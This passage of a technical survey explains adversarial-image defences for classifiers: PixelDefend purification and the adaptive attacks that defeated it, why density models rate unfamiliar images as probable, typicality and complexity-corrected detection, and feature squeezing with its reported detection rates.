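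4. Replace x with the most probable number in the permitted range, and move on to the next value.

Suppose that x is 120 and the radius is 16, which permits values from 104 to 136. If 97 is the most probable value overall under PixelCNN, but 108 is the most probable within the range, the procedure sets the value to 108. All later predictions use 108 instead of 120. The procedure is almost the same as generating a new picture with PixelCNN, except that it stays near the incoming image and always takes the most probable permitted value instead of drawing one at random.

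The greedy procedure does not necessarily find the most probable image. For example, in an image with only two values, the first could be A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. The most probable second value has probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. The greedy procedure picks A and ends with an image of probability 0.18, but starting with B would have given 0.36. In the experiments, purified FGSM images were more probable than before purification but still less probable than clean images. Purified DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images were barely distinguishable from clean ones by their p-values.

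The procedure is also slow, because it must make its 3,072 choices one at a time. Song and colleagues sped it up by storing intermediate results and reached 3.6 images per second on one graphics card. At that speed, purifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 46 minutes.

### Choosing how much to change

A small defence radius may not undo the attack, while a large one can destroy the picture's content. At a radius of 255, the incoming image would place no limit on the result, so the procedure would turn every input into the same picture. Song and colleagues chose a radius that was probably larger than the attacker's budget but still allowed good accuracy on clean images. For CIFAR-10 they used a radius of 16 steps. Even so, purification lowered the ResNet's accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%.

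To reduce this loss, an adaptive version of PixelDefend leaves an image alone if it is already probable and otherwise purifies it with the full radius. (One sentence in the paper states this rule backwards, but the explanation before it makes the intention clear.) For CIFAR-10, the cut-off was 3.2 bits per dimension, slightly above the average for clean test images, so many clean images should pass through unchanged. With a classifier trained on FGSM images, the adaptive version raised accuracy on clean images from 88% to 90%.

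The adaptive version has two drawbacks. Song and colleagues chose the cut-off by checking how well the system withstood the strongest attack on a set of validation images, so, as they acknowledge, this version does depend on knowing the possible attacks. The cut-off also gives the attacker an obvious target, because an adversarial image that scores below 3.2 bits per dimension goes to the classifier unrepaired.

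### Accuracy against static attacks

Song and colleagues compared PixelDefend with other defences on CIFAR-10. The figures below are for the ResNet classifier with an attack budget of 8 steps. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks.

| Defence | Clean | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 15% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
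| Adversarial training with FGSM | 91% | 91% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training with BIM | 87% | 52% | 32% | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Feature squeezing | 84% | 20% | 0% | 75% | 78% | 0% |
| PixelDefend alone | 85% | 46% | 46% | 80% | 78% | 46% |
| Adaptive PixelDefend and adversarial training with FGSM | 90% | 70% | 70% | 81% | 80% | 70% |

PixelDefend alone kept 46% accuracy in the worst case, compared with 32% for the best of the other defences, adversarial training with BIM. Adaptive PixelDefend combined with FGSM training kept 70%, even though FGSM training alone gave no protection against two of the attacks. Song and colleagues suggest that purification leaves some of the perturbation behind, and that a classifier trained on adversarial images is less affected by what remains.

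The results depend heavily on the budget. With 2 steps, PixelDefend alone kept at least 71% accuracy and the combination kept 81%. With 16 steps, these fell to 24% and 56%. The results also depend on the classifier. With VGG, another convolutional network, PixelDefend alone kept 61% at 8 steps. Song and colleagues found a similar improvement on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing, where worst-case accuracy at 25 steps rose from 63% for the best other defence to 84%.

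The attacks that were hardest to detect were the easiest to repair. PixelDefend restored most DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images to the correct label, presumably because those attacks had moved them only just across the decision boundary. The Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the undefended ResNet's accuracy to 0%, yet it did far less damage to PixelDefend than the single-step FGSM attack. An attack that stops as soon as it fools the undefended classifier isn't designed to make changes that survive purification. All the figures in the table come from static attacks of this kind, so they don't set a lower limit on accuracy against an attacker who plans for PixelDefend.

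### When the attacker knows about PixelDefend

Song and colleagues did consider an attacker who targets purification and classification together. They gave three reasons to expect such an attack to fail:

- Purification runs the network so many times in succession that the gradient through the whole process shrinks to almost nothing. When they tried BIM on the complete system, it returned the original images unchanged. Producing 100 images took about 10 hours, and the images did not fool PixelDefend.
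- The likelihood itself is hard to optimise with gradients, as the L-BFGS-B experiment had suggested.
- PixelCNN and the classifier learn separately. A change that makes an image more probable should therefore have little correlation with one that makes the classifier err, so it should be hard to find an image that fools both.

They also promised to publish their code and invited others to attack it.

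In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked an ordinary classifier defended by PixelDefend. The classifier labelled 95% of clean images correctly, but an attack with an L∞ budget of 0.031, or 8 steps of pixel value, cut its accuracy to 9%. Song and colleagues had reported 46% for that budget. Athalye and colleagues also combined PixelDefend with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and found the combination no more robust than adversarial training alone, which kept 47% accuracy in their tests.

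Uesato and colleagues independently reached nearly the same result. They used a faster version of PixelDefend and first confirmed that it kept 75% accuracy on FGSM images made for the undefended classifier. Their adaptive attack then reduced accuracy to 10%. They note that the exact figure may depend on their implementation, and that a longer attack using more computation might find more errors.

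Song and colleagues' first two reasons concerned how hard it is to search for adversarial images, which does not imply that none exist. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for this problem, in which a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker but leaves the classifier's errors in place. They found it in seven of the nine defences they examined, all from the same 2018 conference. They also reject computing time as protection, because slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust.

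The likelihood is also not always hard to optimise. Uesato and colleagues found that gradient descent could raise it when PixelCNN modelled each colour value with a smooth probability curve instead of 256 separate probabilities.

The argument from separate training fails for a different reason. Uncorrelated directions in pixel space are at right angles, so moving along one does not undo progress along the other. A step midway between them makes about 71% as much progress along each direction as a step of the same length taken entirely in that direction. An attacker would face a conflict only if the changes that fool the classifier consistently made the image less probable. Independence between the two networks does not create that conflict, and if anything it makes the attack easier.

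Uesato and colleagues also tested the detector against an informed attacker. With the threshold that had caught 99.7% of static attack images, it now caught none. The new adversarial images stayed within the same budget of 8 steps, and PixelCNN assigned them higher probabilities than the clean images they came from. Song and colleagues had noticed this weakness when they wrote that the model is sensitive in only one direction. Ordinary attacks happened to produce images with low likelihood, but an attacker could avoid this without a larger budget.

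The experiment measured only PixelCNN's likelihood, so it does not show whether those images lie where clean images are common or whether PixelCNN overestimates their likelihood. If PixelCNN overestimates it, a more accurate density model might still detect them. The result is therefore stronger evidence against PixelCNN than against the low-density assumption.

Later researchers kept purification but changed the density model. In *Hilbert-based Generative Defense for Adversarial Examples*, Bai, Feng and colleagues had PixelCNN follow a winding Hilbert curve, which keeps neighbouring pixels closer together in the sequence. They reported that accuracy under Athalye and colleagues' attack rose from 15% to 39%, or to 52% with eight curves, although they stopped the attack after 20 steps. According to *NAPPure*, most purification methods now use diffusion models. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid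 and colleagues, 2026) returns to PixelDefend's original aim of moving each image to a nearby peak of the density, but estimates the density's gradient with a network trained to remove noise.

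## Why can a density model rate the wrong images as probable?

Uesato and colleagues had to search for adversarial images with a high likelihood, but some ordinary pictures already have one, even though they look nothing like the training images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained density models on one collection of images and measured the likelihood of another. Their best-known test pairs CIFAR-10 with SVHN, a collection of small colour photographs of house numbers.

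Most of their results come from Glow, which is a flow, an invertible neural network that converts an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers. Training pushes these numbers to resemble random draws from a bell curve. Because the conversion is reversible, a formula gives the exact density the model assigns to any image. The averages below are in bits per dimension, where lower means more probable.

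| Glow trained on | Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

The gap between CIFAR-10 test images and house numbers is 1.075 bits per dimension. Over 3,072 colour values, this makes a house number about 2 to the power 3,300 times as probable as a CIFAR-10 image. The whole distribution of likelihoods was higher for house numbers, so a few odd pictures did not cause the gap. PixelCNN and variational autoencoders (VAEs), which generate images from a short random code, behaved the same way. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference, and stopping the training early would make little difference either. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. The effect runs in only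 one direction, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

A detector that flags only improbable images, as PixelDefend does with its rank-based p-value, would therefore treat most house numbers as exceptionally normal.

### Where samples from a distribution fall

The CIFAR-10 model assigns a higher density to pictures of house numbers than to the pictures it generates, yet it never generates pictures that look like house numbers. A simple example shows how both can be true in high dimensions.

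A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each were an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the logarithm of the density at a point x would be a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre, so the density would be highest at the centre. But a sample's squared distance from the centre would be a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, which puts the sample about √3,072, or 55.4, from the centre. More than 99.9% of samples would be between 53 and 58 from the centre.

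Samples rarely fall near the centre because there is so little volume there. The volume of a thin shell at distance r grows in proportion to r³⁰⁷¹, while the density falls as e^(−r²/2). The chance of a sample landing in the shell is proportional to the product of the two, which peaks at a distance of about 55.4.

The log-density at the centre exceeds that of a typical sample by 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats, or 0.72 bits per dimension. (A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) If the centre represented a plain grey picture, that picture would have a higher density than any other, yet the distribution would practically never produce it.

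The region where a model's samples fall is called its typical set. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggest that images of house numbers lie outside the typical set of a model trained on CIFAR-10, in a region with high density but so little volume that it is rarely sampled.

### Testing for images that are too probable

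If this is right, a detector should flag images that are too probable as well as those that are not probable enough. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues takes a batch of M images and computes

ε̂ = | (1/M) · Σ −log p(xₘ) − H |

where the sum runs over the batch and H is the entropy of the model, meaning the average of −log p over its own samples. They estimate H from the training images. To set the threshold, they draw many batches at random from clean images that they kept out of training, and choose the value of ε̂ that 99% of those batches stay below.

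In the bell-curve example, this test works well even for one point. Among samples, −log p has a standard deviation of only 39 nats, or 0.018 bits per dimension, so the centre is about 39 standard deviations from the average. The likelihoods of real photographs vary far more. Some clean images in Song and colleagues' data scored more than 1.5 bits per dimension above the average, so a gap of 1.1 bits is much less unusual. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) point out that the known proofs of such tight clustering cover only special families of distributions, and natural images belong to none of them.

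This is why most of the published results are for batches. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, while flagging 1% of CIFAR-10 batches.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, tried the simplest version on single images, scoring each one by how far its log-likelihood is from the average in either direction. With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the area under the ROC curve was 0.832 for house numbers but 0.414 for photographs of celebrities, which is worse than guessing. Wang and colleagues ran much the same test and got 0.69 for house numbers and 0.77 for celebrities. The disagreement may come from how each team trained its model and cropped the photographs, and it suggests that neither set of figures is very dependable.

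Testing more images at once does not help when their likelihoods match those of the training data. A PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST gave pictures of letters almost the same range of likelihoods as clothing, and the typicality test flagged only 1% of letter batches even with 25 images in each. In the bell curve example, a point whose 3,072 coordinates all equal 1 also passes the test, because it is about 55.4 from the centre, the typical distance for a random draw. The test measures only that distance, so it misses that a random draw would almost never have identical coordinates.

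Wang and colleagues therefore test for leftover patterns. They subtract the model's prediction from each colour value and check whether the remainders in one row correlate with those in nearby rows. For familiar images, the remainders should be close to patternless. With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the area was 0.83 for house numbers and 0.97 for celebrities. It was only 0.58 for CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 classes, after they removed the classes that resemble those in CIFAR-10. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, develop a related idea for flows. They find that a flow converts unfamiliar images into noise that is highly atypical in ways the likelihood does not reflect, and they test single images for this.

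### Competing explanations

The typical set describes where the images of house numbers are, but it doesn't explain why a model trained on images of animals and vehicles assigns such high density there.

One explanation is that likelihood mostly measures fine detail. In *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) trained a PixelCNN on CIFAR-10 that predicts each pixel only from earlier ones no more than three rows or columns away, so it cannot learn what a horse looks like. It scored 3.25 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 3.12 for a full PixelCNN (lower means more probable). Both models scored 2.13 on images of house numbers. Learning larger structures therefore improved the full model's score by only 0.13 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and not at all on house numbers. The rest of the likelihood came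 from short-range regularities that most photographs share, such as neighbouring pixels having similar colours.

Serrà and colleagues tested whether simpler images have higher likelihoods. They started with random noise and averaged it over larger and larger blocks until only one flat colour was left. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew. They also losslessly compressed images from 12 datasets and compared the file sizes with the log-likelihoods. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.9 or stronger. File size alone separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 about as badly as PixelCNN++ did, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.077 and 0.083. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports the same dependence on complexity for diffusion models.

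The effect does not require a neural network. Wang and colleagues fitted a plain multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 and got an area of 0.02 for house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues had offered an explanation in 2018. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them, so they "sit inside" CIFAR-10, closer to the middle. For a simplified version of Glow, an approximate calculation predicts that the less varied dataset gets the higher likelihood whatever the model's weights. Consistent with this, moving all pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both datasets.

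Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, express a similar idea in terms of entropy. If Q is the true distribution of some dataset and P the model, then

average of −log P(x) over images from Q = H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)

H(Q) is the entropy of the dataset, the smallest average number of bits that any model could achieve on it. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed when using P instead of the true distribution. Only this second term measures unfamiliarity. A simple dataset can have such low entropy that the total stays low even when the divergence is large.

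A Glow model trained on house numbers scored 2.057 bits per dimension on new house numbers, so the entropy of these images is at most about 2.057 bits per dimension. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 scored 2.389 on the same images, which exceeds their entropy by at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 model is therefore a poor model of house numbers, and it gives them a high likelihood only because they are simple. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) bases a correction on this decomposition into entropy and excess bits, and reports that it restored the expected order across ten pairs of datasets.

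Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, attribute these errors to the prior, the distribution from which a flow or VAE draws the numbers that it converts into an image. The usual prior is a bell curve with one peak, but real data often form separate clusters. A continuous conversion cannot fully split one peak into two, so it leaves a region of high density between the clusters. In a two-dimensional example, a flow with a one-peaked prior gave the data an average log-likelihood of −3.25 and gave points in the empty middle −4.87, nearly as high. With a two-peaked prior, the log-likelihood of the points in the middle fell to −40.11.

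The change also helped with real images, but Kamoi and Kobayashi used only small subsets, such as trousers and trainers from Fashion-MNIST, because a full dataset would need many peaks. The problem persisted when they trained a one-peaked model on trousers alone, even though there were no separate classes to bridge. The prior also cannot explain why PixelCNN fails, because PixelCNN has no prior of this kind.

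The remaining explanation is that the models are wrong about images unlike their training data. If images of house numbers and CIFAR-10 images never overlap, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give every house-number image a likelihood of zero. Real models give these images likelihoods above zero, which Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept as a sign that poor fit may be part of the problem.

Wang and colleagues tested how well models learn the density away from the data. They treated a VAE as the true source of images, because they could closely approximate its density, and trained two other models on 80,000 of its samples. They then made unusual images by setting half of the VAE's code to zero, which raised the true density. Both models also rated these images as more probable on average. But one of them, an energy-based model, largely failed to separate them from ordinary samples, although the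 true densities were further apart than those it assigned. Such a model may be right only by accident when it gives unfamiliar images a low likelihood.

Using a better density model does not reliably fix the problem either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) starts with a Gaussian model that fits the familiar data well and gradually worsens the fit, and detection improves at every step. It also finds that a Diffusion Transformer, a much more capable image generator, can fail badly at detection.

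Simplicity and entropy are the explanations with the most direct evidence, and they are essentially the same explanation, since simple images take few bits to describe. Estimation error probably contributes too, but the experiments do not show how much, because nobody knows the true density of photographs.

### Correcting for simplicity

If simple images get high likelihoods from any reasonable model, comparing two models should cancel the effect. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the detection score

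LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p is the usual density model and p₀ is a background model. They train the background model on the same images after replacing a random share of the pixel values, typically 10% to 20%. This damages objects but leaves general properties such as large dark areas. A low ratio suggests an unfamiliar image.

The argument for the likelihood ratio assumes that an image consists of independent background and content parts, and that both models describe the background equally well. The background terms then cancel, leaving only the content. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem give a more general reason. When averaged over any dataset, both models' log-likelihoods include the dataset's entropy, so subtracting one from the other removes it.

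Ren and colleagues' method reached an area of 0.912 when distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) reimplemented it and got slightly lower values than the published ones, possibly because its network was simpler. The method also requires some idea of what unfamiliar images look like, since Ren and colleagues chose the amount of damage by testing on grey versions of CIFAR-10 images.

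Serrà and colleagues replace the background model with an ordinary image compressor. Their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the size of the compressed file and both terms are in bits per dimension. A high score suggests an unfamiliar image. Suppose the model needs 3.5 bits for a photograph of a dog and the compressor needs 4.5, so that S = −1.0. For a house number, the model needs 2.4 and the compressor 2.9, which gives S = −0.5. The house number is cheaper for both, but the model's advantage over the compressor is smaller, so it now looks more suspicious than the dog.

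The table gives the area under the ROC curve for a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. The two-sided column gives the results for the single-image version of the typicality test.

| Unfamiliar images | Low likelihood | Two-sided | Complexity-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flat colour | 0.006 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| MNIST digits | 0.002 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.832 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.599 | 0.657 | 0.870 |
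| Celebrity faces | 0.624 | 0.414 | 0.776 |
| Small ImageNet photographs | 0.642 | 0.544 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.526 | 0.540 | 0.535 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The correction fixes the most glaring failures but helps little with photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10, some of which show the same kinds of objects and so are not truly unfamiliar. The result can also depend heavily on the compressor. With Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, the area for MNIST digits was 0.997 using the FLIF format but 0.493 using JPEG2000. Wang and colleagues found a pair of datasets on which the score did worse than guessing, with an area of 0.39 for CIFAR-10 images against a model trained on small ImageNet photographs.

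Zhang and colleagues instead divide the full model's likelihood by that of their short-sighted model, so the score reflects only the larger structures that the full model captures. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) objects that all such corrections reduce an image to one or a few numbers. It proposes comparing likelihoods from many points inside a model, though for batches of images rather than single ones.

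### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise an objection that would remain even if the model were exactly right. Density is probability per unit of length or volume, so it changes when the scale of measurement stretches or shrinks. If z = f(x) is a new coordinate that increases with x, then

density of z = density of x ÷ f′(x)

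where f′(x) is the rate at which the new scale stretches the old one at x.

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The point A at x = 0.1 has density 0.2, and the point B at x = 0.9 has density 1.8, so A looks more anomalous. If the same data are recorded as z = x⁴, the density is divided by the stretching rate, 4x³, and becomes 2x/(4x³), or 1/(2x²). This is 50 at A and about 0.62 at B, so now B looks more anomalous, even though z can be converted back to x without loss. With z = x², the density would be 1 everywhere and no point would look anomalous.

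Le Lan and Dinh prove that for practically any continuous, positive ranking of the points, some reversible change of coordinates turns that ranking into the density. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The typicality test has the same weakness because it also uses the density. Le Lan and Dinh argue that a detector should not depend on the choice of coordinates, and pixel values are one arbitrary way among many to record a scene.

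One reply assumes that unfamiliar data never overlap with familiar data. Unfamiliar data would then have a density of zero, which stays zero in all coordinates, so a perfect model would detect them however they were recorded. On this view, the observed failures must be errors of estimation. Le Lan and Dinh respond that even the slightest Gaussian noise gives every image a positive density, and that anomalies may well have a small chance of occurring in the familiar data.

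Another reply is to accept the objection and state the hidden assumption. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that likelihood is the best possible detection score if unfamiliar data are spread uniformly. But data that are uniform in x are not uniform in x⁴, so choosing coordinates amounts to guessing where anomalies will fall. Dividing by a background density makes this guess explicit, and the resulting ratio does not depend on the coordinates. In the example, suppose the background is uniform in x, with density 1. The ratio at A is 0.2/1 = 0.2. In the new coordinate, the background density at A is 1/(4 × 0.1³) = 250, and the ratio is 50/250, still 0.2.

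The argument is also weaker for PixelCNN with 256 categories than for flows, because relabelling the pixel values does not change a picture's probability. Le Lan and Dinh concede that their proof doesn't apply directly to such discrete data, though they note that the choice of categories is arbitrary. PixelCNN still assigns higher probability to house numbers than to images like those it was trained on, so the choice of coordinates cannot be the whole explanation.

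### From unfamiliar pictures to small changes

Images of house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 images in content, contrast and texture. An adversarial image has the same content as the clean image it came from, and each pixel value differs by at most a few steps. Nalisnick and colleagues drew this distinction in 2018, saying they were interested in ordinary datasets not built to attack a model.

Density models' preference for simple images helps detect static attacks such as FGSM, because the fine pattern these attacks add makes an image more complex. Random noise was the only unfamiliar set in the table that plain likelihood separated perfectly, although this noise is much stronger than an 8-step perturbation.

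If the average likelihood of FGSM images is lower than that of clean images, as it was in Song and colleagues' experiment, the model is detecting a real mismatch between the altered images and the distribution it learned. Average likelihood can fall only if the images' entropy or their mismatch with the model increases. FGSM can't increase entropy because it is a fixed rule that turns each clean image into one altered image, and no fixed rule can increase the entropy of a set of images.

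But an adaptive attacker can use the same preference to raise an image's likelihood, by smoothing the fine texture and slightly reducing the contrast within the same perturbation budget. This helps to explain how Uesato and colleagues made adversarial images that PixelCNN rated as more probable than the clean originals. A two-sided test would catch an attacker who went too far, as it catches flat colours. However, an attacker can adjust the image to aim for the average likelihood of clean images instead of the highest possible one, whereas a photograph of a house number is fixed.

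The corrections may even discard useful evidence. Ren and colleagues' ratio is supposed to cancel the background and make the score depend on the content, but the content of an adversarial image is ordinary. Zhang and colleagues' ratio divides out short-range detail, which contains most of the perturbation. Serrà and colleagues' score subtracts the image's compressed size from −log₂ p(x), but a perturbed image also takes more bits to compress, so the subtraction cancels part of the rise in −log₂ p(x).

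The choice of coordinates matters less when comparing an adversarial image with its own original, because their pixel values are so close. For example, squaring all pixel values stretches the scale at 128 only about 7% more than at 120. This changes the comparison by at most 0.09 bits for that value, and the effects of raising some values and lowering others partly cancel. But a detector does not have the original, so it has to compare the image with unrelated clean images, whose likelihoods differ for reasons that have nothing to do with an attack.

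## How does feature squeezing detect attacks without a density model?

Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi proposed in *Feature Squeezing* (2017), compares a classifier's predictions for an incoming image and a simplified copy of it. The detector makes this copy because it doesn't have the original image to compare against, and it flags the incoming image if the two predictions differ too much. Feature squeezing needs no density model because it doesn't estimate how probable an image is. It uses clean images only to set the threshold for how much the predictions may differ.

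Feature squeezing assumes that clean images contain more detail than the classifier needs, so its prediction should stay the same when some of that detail is removed. It also assumes that an attack depends on the detail, so removing it should undo the attack. Xu and colleagues argue that the surplus detail gives attackers more ways to alter an image. For example, a grey pixel can take 256 values, although people can read a handwritten digit in pure black and white. Simplifying turns many slightly different images into the same image, which leaves the attacker with fewer useful changes.

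Feature squeezing therefore only needs the classifier's predictions to be less stable on adversarial images than on clean ones. The adversarial images don't need to have low density or lie off the data manifold. The detector also ignores anything that doesn't affect the prediction. A grainy photograph, which PixelDefend would probably reject, can pass if the classifier gives the same answer before and after squeezing. So can a house number or a plain grey square, even if it looks nothing like the clean images.

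### Three ways to simplify an image

The first squeezer reduces the bit depth, the number of bits that store each colour value. For a value x between 0 and 1 and a new depth of i bits, it computes

squeezed x = round(x · (2ⁱ − 1)) / (2ⁱ − 1)

With 4 bits, only 16 levels remain, spaced 17 steps apart on the scale from 0 to 255. Every value from 111 to 127 becomes 119, so if an attack moves a value from 120 to 125, squeezing removes the change. But if it moves a value from 126 to 129, the squeezed values are 119 and 136, and a change of 3 steps has grown to 17. Rounding removes small changes more often than large ones. If colour values are evenly spread, a 3-step change crosses a rounding boundary about 18% of the time and an 8-step change about 47% of the time.

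MNIST is an especially easy case because nearly all its pixels have values below 0.2 or above 0.8. Reducing pixels to 1 bit turns every value below 0.5 black and the rest white, so a change of 0.3 has no effect on values in those ranges.

The second squeezer, median smoothing, replaces each pixel value with the median of a small window around it. A 2 × 2 window has two middle values, and Xu and colleagues use the larger. If the window contains 50, 52, 54 and 255, the result is 54, so an isolated bright pixel disappears. This makes median smoothing suited to countering L0 attacks, which change a few pixels by a large amount.

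The third squeezer, non-local means, finds similar small patches across a wider area and averages them. Random differences between the patches tend to cancel, while shared edges remain.

Xu and colleagues first measured how accurately a CIFAR-10 classifier labelled squeezed images. The table includes the L2 and L0 versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

| Squeezer | Clean | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner L2 | Carlini-Wagner L0 |
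|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.84% | 15% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 4-bit depth | 93.11% | 21% | 29% | 84% | 7% |
| 2 × 2 median | 89.29% | 38% | 56% | 87% | 88% |
| Non-local means | 91.18% | 27% | 46% | 84% | 11% |

Both assumptions hold fairly well for the L2 attack, since squeezing restores most of the labels and lowers accuracy on clean images by at most 5.6 percentage points. Only median smoothing works against the L0 attack, and none of the squeezers does well against FGSM.

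Xu and colleagues advise against classifying only the squeezed image, because an attacker could exploit the squeezer. For example, an image made only of the greys 0.49 and 0.51 looks blank to a person, but 1-bit squeezing can turn it into any black-and-white picture. Comparing the predictions before and after squeezing should reveal this attack.

### The detection score

The classifier's output is a list of probabilities, one for each class, that add up to 1. If p is the list for the incoming image and q the list for the squeezed copy, the detection score is the L1 distance between them:

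score = |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |p_C − q_C|

where C is the number of classes. The score is 0 if the predictions are identical and 2 if the classifier is certain of one class before squeezing and of another class afterwards.

Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) for an image before squeezing and (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) after. The score is 0.80 + 0.79 + 0.01 = 1.60, which is above the threshold of 1.1402 that Xu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, so the detector flags the image. For another image, the outputs are (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) before and (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) after. The score is 0.10 + 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.20, so the image passes.

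The score is twice the amount of probability that moves between classes, so reaching a threshold of 1.1402 requires about 57% of the probability to move. The label can change without the score reaching the threshold. If the output changes from (0.52, 0.46, 0.02) to (0.46, 0.52, 0.02), the score is only 0.12.

Since the operator doesn't know which attack to expect, the full detector uses several squeezers. It scores each squeezed copy against the incoming image and keeps the highest score. Scores of 0.15, 1.60 and 0.40 from three squeezers would give a joint score of 1.60. But on a clean image, the highest score comes from whichever squeezer damages the image most, which tends to raise the threshold.

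Xu and colleagues set the threshold without using any attacks, by scoring a set of clean images and choosing a value that no more than 5% of them exceeded. But the design still depends on the attacks, because they tried several combinations of squeezers on adversarial images and reported the one that detected the most across all the attacks.

### Results against static attacks

Xu and colleagues evaluated the detector with eleven attacks. For three of them, FGSM, BIM and DeepFool, any wrong label counted as a success. The other eight came from four targeted attacks, each run once with the next class in the list as its target and once with the class to which the classifier gave the lowest probability. These four were the L∞, L2 and L0 versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack and the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which, like the L0 version, changes only a few pixels. For each dataset,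 the researchers attacked the first 100 images that the classifier labelled correctly. They left out DeepFool on MNIST because its images were unrecognisable, and JSMA on ImageNet because it needed too much memory.

They then added an equal number of clean images and split the collection at random, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. The detection rates below count only adversarial images that fooled the classifier.

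| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit depth, 2 × 2 median | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit depth, 2 × 2 median, non-local means | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% | 0.957 |
| ImageNet | 5-bit depth, 2 × 2 median, non-local means | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% | 0.942 |

The thresholds show how well the assumption about clean images holds on each dataset. On MNIST, squeezing shifts less than 0.15% of the probability between classes for about 95% of clean images. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, some clean images lose more than half of the probability assigned to their original prediction, so the threshold has to be hundreds of times higher. The false positive rate for ImageNet also exceeded the 5% target, perhaps because the threshold was set using only about 450 clean images.

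A short companion paper, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), used a CIFAR-10 classifier that labelled only 78.3% of clean images correctly. Median smoothing alone caught 95% of Carlini-Wagner images but also flagged 20% of clean ones. The paper attributes these false positives to the poor classifier, whose predictions for many clean images were already unstable.

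Detection rates differed widely between attacks, which the overall rates don't show. On CIFAR-10, the joint detector caught at least 98% of the images from every version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, but only 20.8% of FGSM images and 55% of BIM images. On ImageNet, it caught 43.4% of FGSM images and 64.4% of BIM images. Six of the eleven CIFAR-10 attacks were versions of Carlini-Wagner, so a different mix of attacks could have given a much lower overall rate.

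Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, found a similar pattern when they used feature squeezing as a baseline on CIFAR-10. The method told clean and adversarial images apart with 86.0% accuracy for Carlini-Wagner, 82.7% for AutoAttack and 60.9% for FGSM. For an attack that alters an image's spatial frequencies, accuracy was 50.0%, the same as guessing.

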